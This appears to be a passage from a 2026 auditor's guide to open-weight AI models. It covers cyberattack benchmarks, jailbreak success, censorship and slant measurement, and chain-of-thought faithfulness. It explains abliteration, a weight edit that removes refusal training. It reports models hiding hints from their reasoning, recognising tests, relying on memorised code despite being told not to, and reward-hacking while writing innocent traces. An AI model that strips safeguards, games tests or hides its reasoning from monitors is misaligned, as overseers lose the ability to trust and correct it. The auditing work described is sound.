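GLM-5.2's refusals were inconsistent. CAISI asked it 30 questions that plainly stated a malicious purpose, such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which require a working attack without giving a purpose. Refusing all such tasks would also block security researchers who do this work legitimately. However, an attacker can get help from GLM-5.2 by leaving out the motive. The model also answered sensitive biology questions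 more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models.

Later that month, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. TechInformed notes that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the gap between step 17 and step 28.5 is larger than it looks.

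Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The model never reached arbitrary code execution, which the strongest models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes ran these tests before Moonshot released the weights, so an auditor with the weights should repeat at least a few of the tests.

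The gap has narrowed since. In September 2026, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete ExploitBench attacks in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference well within chance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro has no equivalent assessment yet. NIST's list of CAISI publications included none in early December 2026, so a deployer considering that model would have to commission tests or rely on Moonshot's own.

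### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI keeps PortBench and its hijacking and safeguard tests private, so outsiders can't inspect the questions or rerun the tests. The usual defence is that developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates scores. V4 Pro's results fit that pattern to some extent. It appeared to be about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, and eight months behind on CAISI's. But V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public, so it may simply be worse at the skills that CAISI's harder benchmarks measure.

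Independent tests answer the secrecy objection better. AISI used its own tasks and, like CAISI, found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, although on long simulated attacks it placed GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5. AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. These results make it unlikely that CAISI's findings came from a peculiarity of its private questions, although the two institutes work together closely, so AISI is not a sceptical checker.

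An evaluator could also run many benchmarks and publish only the unflattering results. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results. Its full table supports this, since it includes several tests on which V4 Pro matched or beat an American model. However, one of its charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro fell behind, and a reader who looks only at that chart will underrate the model.

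The choice of comparison model matters most for costs. In 2025, CAISI reported that an American model, GPT-5-mini according to iHLS, cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which performed similarly on AISI's hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much.

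Both comparisons are defensible. CAISI's suits a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model, though its price filter excludes the American models that would make V4 Pro look cheap by comparison. AISI's shows how much the cost of a given level of hacking skill fell within five months.

CAISI's data don't support the broad political claims in the 2025 press release, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the evaluation showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In figures CAISI published that December, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the American open-weight model, on six of eight capability benchmarks. Deployers also can't infer much about other Chinese developers from DeepSeek's security problems, since GLM-5.2 proved resistant to hijacking less than a year later.

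CAISI's mandate also gives readers reason to check its choices. NIST's page for the renamed centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists evaluating "adversary" systems and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards among its tasks. But CAISI has since published some results favourable to Chinese developers, including V4 Pro's low costs, and has explained its methods in enough detail for readers to find the weak points. Auditors can therefore use its tables without accepting the claims in its press release.

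### Why refusals reveal little about misuse

Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3 than with earlier models. It held back the weights for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the protections included training the model to reject malicious tasks and systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring systems don't carry over to a downloaded copy, but the training does.

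One way to undo that training, known as abliteration, needs no new training data beyond a set of example requests. The user records the model's activations on requests it refuses and on harmless requests it answers, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction *r* in the activations that is closely tied to refusing. With *r* scaled to length one, the user edits the weights so that every vector *x* a layer would have added to the residual stream becomes:

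*x* − (*x* · *r*) *r*

Here *x* · *r* measures how far *x* points along *r*, so the edit deletes the part of *x* that lies along *r* and leaves the rest. The model then largely stops refusing and usually keeps most of its other abilities. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

Many attackers won't need to go that far. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose these tests and competes with Z.ai, so the choice deserves some suspicion. But *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the model refused none of 13 attack scenarios.

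CAISI describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on the harmful help a determined user could get. It tested only prompts, not copies of the model whose refusals had been removed, and a determined user could write better prompts or edit the weights. If one open-weight model answers 5% of malicious requests and another answers 90%, the first is harder for a casual user to misuse, but there may be little difference for someone willing to edit the weights. To judge the misuse risk of an open-weight model, an auditor should therefore mostly ignore refusals and look at what the model is capable of. Capability scores may also be slightly low. AISI thinks its own are, because it did not tune its set-up for each open-weight model.

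None of this shows how much harm follows. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its weights were released, and used this to argue against banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is weak evidence against the direst warnings, since attackers rarely announce which model they used and investigations can take longer than a month.

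Hijacking results are more reliable because someone who hides an instruction in a letter to the housing office can't edit the weights on the office's server. If the office runs the same weights that CAISI tested, the model's resistance to hijacking protects the office. Fine-tuning could weaken that resistance, so an office that adapts the model should run the hijacking tests again.

### What tests can miss

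If an auditor gives a model 1,000 test applications and finds no serious errors, the model may still have a low error rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, an office that handles 40,000 applications a year would make about 120 serious errors. After *n* error-free tests, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, which is very loose for small samples. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit tasks, but a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would produce that result about 6% of the time.

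This calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the real ones. If all 1,000 applications were in English, they provide little evidence about applications in Polish. Attackers also break this assumption, because they search for the one wording that works. A backdoor might respond only to a phrase that no tester would think to try.

A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. To test GLM-5.3, Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Pogorelec reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had relied partly on its memory of the original code. Sometimes this only confirmed what the model had already found, but a model that remembers the original can spot the change without understanding the flaw. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this, because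 the memory is in the weights. Irregular then explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so anyway. An auditor who checked only the final answers would have recorded these runs as successes and missed the broken rule. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorised code.

The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. A simulated office full of invented emails, or a network with a convenient path to every machine, doesn't look quite real. Some models have written in their reasoning traces that they think they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will get the same results, on the tests it recognises, as a model that always behaves well, so running more tests of the same kind won't distinguish them.

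Auditors can make a test harder for a model to recognise by building it from real records with personal details removed. They can also vary the features that might reveal it is a test to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and search the reasoning traces for remarks about being tested. Finding no such remarks is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test, because a model doesn't have to write down everything that influences its answer.

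## Measuring censorship and political slant

Political censorship is one of the few hidden behaviours for which auditors know roughly where to look. China has published rules on what AI services may not generate, and researchers have long lists of subjects that its government suppresses online. Testers can ask Chinese models about those subjects and compare the answers with those of models from other countries. The results also show how a model can withhold something it has learned, which matters even to deployers with no interest in Chinese politics.

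Slant is a broader problem than censorship. A model can answer every question and still consistently favour one government's account.

### Why an answer is missing or wrong

Suppose a chatbot gives no useful answer about the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The auditor has four explanations to consider:

| Explanation | What the user sees | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The chat service blocked the answer | An error, a stock apology or an answer that disappears | Put the question to the downloaded weights |
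| The model refused | An apology that the model generated | See whether the downloaded weights also refuse, with no filters running |
| The model gave a false answer despite having the facts | A fluent answer that denies or leaves out key facts | Ask many times and in unusual ways, and see whether the facts appear |
| The model never learned the facts | A vague or invented answer | Try the same methods, and compare with equally obscure questions on harmless subjects |

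The last two are the hardest to separate. An auditor who extracts the facts has shown that the model had them, but one who fails may not have found the right method.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied blocking by decrypting the traffic between a browser and five Chinese chat services. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. Depending on the service, filters intervened when the question arrived, around the web search, or while the answer was being sent to the user. When the researchers asked Qwen's service who leads China, it sent the browser a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed only a content warning.

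Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu's service blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. Four of the services blocked the same questions on arrival all five times. Blocking of answers was much less consistent. Only 29 of 349 cases recurred in all five tests, so an auditor who asks a question only once can easily miss a block. DeepSeek's service showed no on-screen warning when it blocked a question on arrival, so only the network traffic distinguished the block from a refusal by the model.

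Because of these filters, a test on the developer's website can overstate the censorship in the weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, while the answers of a copy hosted by Amazon Web Services did not.

Some of R1's censorship is in the weights themselves. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike ran the raw weights without filters. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, whereas Western models almost always complied. R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning trace and then produced a one-line refusal.

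*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) found a similar pattern when R1 was asked to comment on 646 topics from an archive of censored Chinese articles. Twelve topics produced an error or an empty reply. For another 72, the reasoning trace mentioned the topic's keywords but the final answer contained none of them. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to China. The study used DeepSeek's own API, so a filter could have replaced some of the answers, but CrowdStrike's test makes it likely that at least part of the behaviour is in the weights.

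### What China requires and what its models do

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. According to the regulator, 238 services did so in 2024. Article 21 punishes violations under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. A Chinese developer therefore has good reason both to train a model to avoid forbidden subjects and to put filters around it, since neither method is fully reliable.

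*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the most careful comparison of Chinese and foreign models. Pan and Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, events that China had censored on social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. For most models, they asked every question in 100 separate conversations.

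When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The two groups differed less clearly in false answers. DeepSeek gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM did so about 8% of the time, within the 6–10% range of the GPT models. An auditor who measured only false answers would therefore have missed almost all of BaiChuan's censorship. The automatic grading agreed with human graders only 83% of the time, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

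One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Censorship could explain this answer, but so could hallucination caused by too little training data about Liu.

Pan and Xu used two comparisons to investigate why Chinese models refused more often than American ones. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, which counts against Chinese training text as the explanation. The researchers also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that China allows people to discuss. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, which counts against the idea that they are just less capable or more cautious in general.

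The second comparison does less to rule out the training-data explanation, because decades of censorship have removed the same sensitive subjects from Chinese websites. But a model that lacks information would be more likely to give vague or invented answers than to apologise, so deliberate compliance with the rules is the most plausible explanation for most of the refusals. Either explanation could account for the false answers. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the Measures, refused least, but it is a single model with academic origins. Pan and Xu say that their study does not establish what caused the censorship.

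Seven of their nine models date from 2023, so these refusal rates are not a reliable guide to current models. The researchers also used APIs, so filters may have contributed to the results. But their questions are public, and an auditor can put them to downloaded weights. Some apparently harmless questions are also worth adding, since DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

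CAISI measures slant more directly, by counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points a model's answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. CAISI added questions after its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable.

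The effect of language appears to vary from model to model. Language made nearly a fourfold difference for Kimi, but in Pan and Xu's study it mattered much less than a model's origin.

### Facts that a model has but doesn't give

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested whether censored models contain the facts they deny, using two Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models often made false statements about subjects such as Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang, but occasionally answered correctly.

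The researchers generated 960 questions, kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, and set aside ten of those to tune their methods. For the other 90, they compiled over 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini's answers. Each fact had to appear in at least three of 20 answers and pass a check by a Google model. They then asked each Qwen model every question ten times and counted how many of the facts it stated or contradicted. Because they chose questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, the results can't show how often Qwen gives false answers in general.

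They compared several ways of getting the truth out:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text completion | The auditor drops the chat template and writes a document in which a "censored Chinese AI" avoids the question, then has the model continue with the answer of an "unbiased AI" | Among the best |
| Examples in the prompt | The auditor puts 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question | Among the best |
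| Honesty fine-tuning | The auditor trains the model on honest answers about unrelated subjects | Among the best, especially for the smaller model |
| Starting the model's answer | The auditor writes the first words and has the model continue | Helped, but increased false statements in the smaller model |
| Continuing the user's turn | The auditor has the model write what the user might say next | Failed, with less honest results than ordinary questions |

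Across ten ordinary answers to each question, the smaller model correctly gave 26% of the facts, which rose to 73% after honesty fine-tuning. The training examples contained nothing about the censored subjects, so the facts must already have been in the weights. Missing knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain most of the original false answers. The first two methods also worked on DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, although no method removed every falsehood.

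Some of these methods probably work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model more honest. Examples of ordinary conversation helped even when they had nothing to do with truthfulness. Plain text completion also encourages the model to write as a critic of the Chinese government, and it could invent accusations in that role. An auditor should therefore treat the outputs as leads to check against other sources. The researchers' list of facts has a related weakness, since American models both supplied and checked it.

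Casademunt and colleagues also tried to detect false answers without changing them. Their simplest method was to show the censored model its own answer, present it as another model's work and ask whether it was accurate. This worked nearly as well as giving the answer to GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate or biased was less reliable. The larger model also reported inaccuracy or bias after some truthful answers, and the smaller one did so more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

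A third method used a probe, a simple formula that classifies activations. The researchers trained it on pairs of identical statements, one preceded by an instruction to be accurate and the other by an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe did about as well as self-classification on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. It takes less compute, though, because the model doesn't have to write out a verdict on each answer.

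An auditor can use self-classification to sort through thousands of answers, but first needs to check the method on questions with known answers. These tests cover falsehoods about a dozen well-known political subjects, so a method that works on them may fail on a model that conceals something else.

### Whether political words make code less secure

CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words could degrade work that has nothing to do with politics. It gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1 with 121 versions of the system prompt and repeated each combination five times, for 30,250 responses. The versions described who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. Another language model graded the security of the code from 1 to 5. On 85 responses that a person also graded, the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

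With no added description, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% was vulnerable. CrowdStrike described this rise of 8.2 percentage points as a relative increase of almost 50%.

A rough calculation shows how much chance could explain. Fifty tasks with five repeats give 250 responses per wording. If those responses are independent:

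z = (0.272 − 0.19) ÷ √(0.231 × 0.769 × 2/250) ≈ 2.2

A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, which meets the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison. But among 121 comparisons, about six should meet that threshold by chance alone. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 121, which requires a z of about 3.5, and the Tibet result is well below that.

This calculation may understate or overstate the evidence. Every wording used the same 50 tasks, so comparing the wordings task by task could give a stronger result. But five responses to the same task tend to be similar, so they contain less information than five independent ones. CrowdStrike says that several wordings, including ones that mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, had statistically significant effects. One test of all the politically sensitive wordings together would be more convincing than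 any single comparison, but readers would need the results for every wording to run it.

The headline comparison also changes two things, because the prompt mentions both an industrial control system and Tibet. A prompt that placed the same system in another country would be a better control. Even if Tibet made the difference, the cause might not be political. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that there may be less good programming material connected with regions like Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on the Party's positions may have led the model to associate these groups with negative qualities, and that this carried over into its code, but nobody has tested that explanation on R1.

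The only public attempt to replicate the result, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, failed. It was posted on the forum LessWrong by a researcher using the name gersonkroiz. In the closest repetition, gersonkroiz and a collaborator compared two of CrowdStrike's sensitive wordings with a control, using 20 tasks and five repeats, and saw no noticeable difference. But with 100 responses per wording, a test would detect a true rise from 19% to 27.2% only about 28% of the time. The graders also rated about 85% of the code as vulnerable even without a sensitive wording, so the tasks or the standard must have differed greatly from CrowdStrike's. gersonkroiz notes that CrowdStrike's post leaves out many details of the design.

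The effect on code quality is therefore possible but unconfirmed. CrowdStrike's finding about refusals is firmer, because the gap between 45% and almost none is far too large to be due to chance.

The housing office could adapt the design to its own work by taking several hundred real applications with personal details removed and making two copies of each. In one copy the applicant volunteers for a Uyghur cultural association, and in the other for a Polish one. If the recommendations change more often in one direction than the other, the office has found a problem that a general test would miss. It should hide the association's name from the person or model grading the results.

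### What derivatives inherit

Many companies encounter Chinese models only through derivatives, and some derivatives lose the censorship. The San Francisco company CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher to train OpenAI's gpt-oss models on financial reasoning. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that the DeepSeek model responded that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, whereas the derivative responded that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

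CTGT's founder, posting as cgorlla, gave the details on the forum Hacker News in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The company wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere. One pair covered the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, which both involved mass famine. Four AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100. On the main political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the Chinese and foreign subjects differed by about 45 points. Each derivative's gap was within one point of the gap for the American model it started from.

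Matched pairs are a good design because they separate a reluctance to discuss China from a reluctance to discuss atrocities in general. But the training data contained nothing sensitive about China, so the derivatives weren't trained on any examples of DeepSeek avoiding a question. Earlier research found that a trait can pass through unrelated data when teacher and student start from the same weights, and here they did not. The result is reassuring for a company that trains an American model on a Chinese model's financial answers, but it doesn't show what happens if the student is also Chinese or if the training data include political questions. CTGT sells custom models, though it says it doesn't use Chinese models to make them.

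Other evidence is mixed. DeepSeek trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on R1's outputs. Casademunt and colleagues left this model out of their study because it made false statements much less often than R1. CrowdStrike found that the same model often showed stronger biases than R1 in coding tasks. Both findings can be right because false statements about history and insecure code are different behaviours, so neither test can show that the model is free of censorship.

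Fine-tuning a Chinese model can make it more or less truthful about censored subjects. In Casademunt's study, Qwen3 became more truthful after training on a standard set of everyday questions and answers, but less truthful after training on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek. The study also cites earlier work in which refusals that followed the Party line persisted in models advertised as "decensored". Comparing a modified model with its base model may show which internal features control its political answers.

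### Slant in American models

American models can pick up Chinese state messaging from their training data. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found 3.1 million documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web text, that matched material scripted or curated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, about 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the matching share reached 24%.

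The researchers then continued training Meta's Llama 2 on such material. After only 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese were more pro-government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. They couldn't repeat this experiment on closed models, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and English and had nine people compare the answers without knowing which language each came from. *AI models can't hallucinate away Chinese censorship* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

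The Llama experiment shows that state media can cause this slant, but it doesn't show how much of the slant in Claude or GPT comes from state media. Chinese text that the state didn't write may also be more favourable to China than English text is. Waight and colleagues also found that, across 37 countries, models tended to describe a government more favourably in its country's main language if the country had little press freedom. This is a correlation, but it makes an explanation specific to China less likely.

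American models also refuse to criticise some governments more often than others. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from American companies and DeepSeek to write flyers and poems criticising leaders and governments. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), gives average refusal rates of 34% for five countries that punish such criticism, including China and Saudi Arabia, and 14% for five that don't. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where no law punishing such criticism applied.

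The averages hide large differences between models. According to Osmonbekov, Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Llama 4 Maverick, an American open-weight model, did the same. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. With five requests per leader, the difference in how Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick treated the two leaders is convincing, but smaller differences are not.

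The Board couldn't determine the cause. Developers may have trained their models to respect local laws or avoid endangering users, or the models may have learned the pattern from their training data. The models' own explanations didn't help. Some cited a policy against criticising named world leaders, but the same models then wrote the flyer about Trump or King Charles.

The Board's 34% measures refusals to help with political expression, such as writing a protest flyer, while DeepSeek's 36% in Pan and Xu's study measures refusals to give facts, such as who Liu Xiaobo was. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions, which were the same for every model. The available evidence therefore shows much heavier censorship of facts about China in the Chinese models, and a narrower but real unevenness in several American ones.

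A slant that most American models share is harder to find, because researchers often use those models as the standard. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found no significant divergence between DeepSeek-R1 and its mostly Western comparison models on 100 sensitive questions about the United States. That could mean the models all answered fairly or all leaned the same way. To tell which, an auditor needs a standard that doesn't come from the models, such as a list of facts people have checked against documents.

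## Explaining why a model gave a particular answer

Tests on hundreds of questions show how a model tends to behave, but a person it has turned down wants to know about one answer. Suppose a bank uses an open-weight reasoning model to screen loan applications. The model recommends declining a £10,000 loan to a 29-year-old who earns £35,000, has £400 in a current account and was out of work for six months last year. Its reasoning trace discusses the salary at length and never mentions the time out of work. The applicant asks why, and the bank asks an auditor. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

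A useful explanation first has to be faithful to what the model computed. "The salary is too low for a loan of this size" may be a sensible reason to decline a loan even if it played no part in the model's decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness down into conditions that an auditor can test. Replacing a stated reason with its opposite must change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasons and not on some other factor. The explanation must also include every critical factor, though it doesn't have to describe every internal calculation. If the model declined the loan because of the applicant's surname, a faithful explanation must say so, even though that is a bad reason.

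The explanation should also identify what would have changed the answer, and it has to suit its reader. A list of several thousand active features does not help an applicant, who needs to know what to do differently, or the bank's engineers, who need to know what to fix.

### Reading the reasoning trace

A model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, is the easiest explanation to get for its answer, and many people accept it as the explanation. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning reflecting the model's actual computation.

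To test whether a model's reasoning trace reveals what caused its answer, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

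Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 models that the study classes as open-weight, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young used two methods to measure whether the traces acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the trace relied on the hint. In the second, a pipeline counted any trace with a matching keyword, such as "professor", as an acknowledgement and sent only the rest to a panel of three models.

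| Model | Developer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | DeepSeek (China) | 90% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | Allen Institute for AI (US) | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 75% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Alibaba (China) | 68% | 99% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | Nvidia (US) | 61% | 67% |
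| Seed-1.6-Flash | ByteDance (China) | 40% | 37% |

Neither nationality nor size predicts the results well, but they depend heavily on the choice of judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the twelve models by one measure and first by the other. Across all models, the two measures give 69.7% and 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1's 75% is almost double the figure from 2025. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement or an updated copy of the model could explain the difference. An auditor who reads that a model is "75% faithful" therefore needs to know which hints and which judge produced the number.

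How often traces acknowledged the hint also depended on the kind of hint. According to Claude Sonnet 4, they acknowledged it 79% of the time when it came from supposed unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of the time when the hint was that the model itself had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. A note in the bank's file that the applicant had been declined before seems closer to the second kind.

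The final answer is a much worse guide than the trace to why a model answered as it did. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. DeepSeek-R1's trace and final answer also differed when it planned code for Falun Gong in the trace and then refused to write it. A bank that keeps only the model's final recommendation discards the better evidence of why the model made it.

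In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than false. A model computes many things in parallel, so any short account in words must omit some of them. Zaman and Srivastava replaced each trace that hadn't mentioned the hint with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so those traces had affected the answers even though they omitted the hint.

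They also generated many traces for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned it reached about 90% for Google's small Gemma 3 model, but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. For hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, generating more traces barely raised the chance of a mention. A model can reach 90% even if any single trace is unlikely to mention the hint. If every question were equally likely to produce a mention, a 13% chance per trace would be enough, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89.

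Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't make a trace worthless. But the loan applicant received a decision based on one trace, and if that trace left out the decisive factor, it is a bad explanation, whatever we call the fault. Their method is still useful to an auditor, who can generate 50 traces for the same application, list every factor the traces mention, and test each one.

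A trace can also continue after the answer is effectively settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b at successive points and made the models answer immediately. They also trained probes to predict the final answer from the activations. On questions that mostly require recall, both methods predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, long before another model could identify it by reading the trace. On graduate-level science questions, R1's answer became predictable from its activations and from its text at about the same rate, which suggests that the written reasoning helped produce the answer.

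The auditor can truncate the trace in the loan example in the same way. If the model declines the application as often with only the first paragraph of its trace as with the full trace, the later paragraphs probably had little effect on the decision.

### When training has shaped the trace

Developers can make traces less informative without meaning to. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during training, while words about them in its reasoning became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning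 didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise applies to the same count of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2). Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, so the penalty was the likely cause.

A training penalty may make a model's reasoning misleading even if it doesn't target the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication study on open models, used a common penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those it produced before reinforcement learning. Models trained with this penalty learned to take shortcuts while writing reasoning traces about solving the problem properly.

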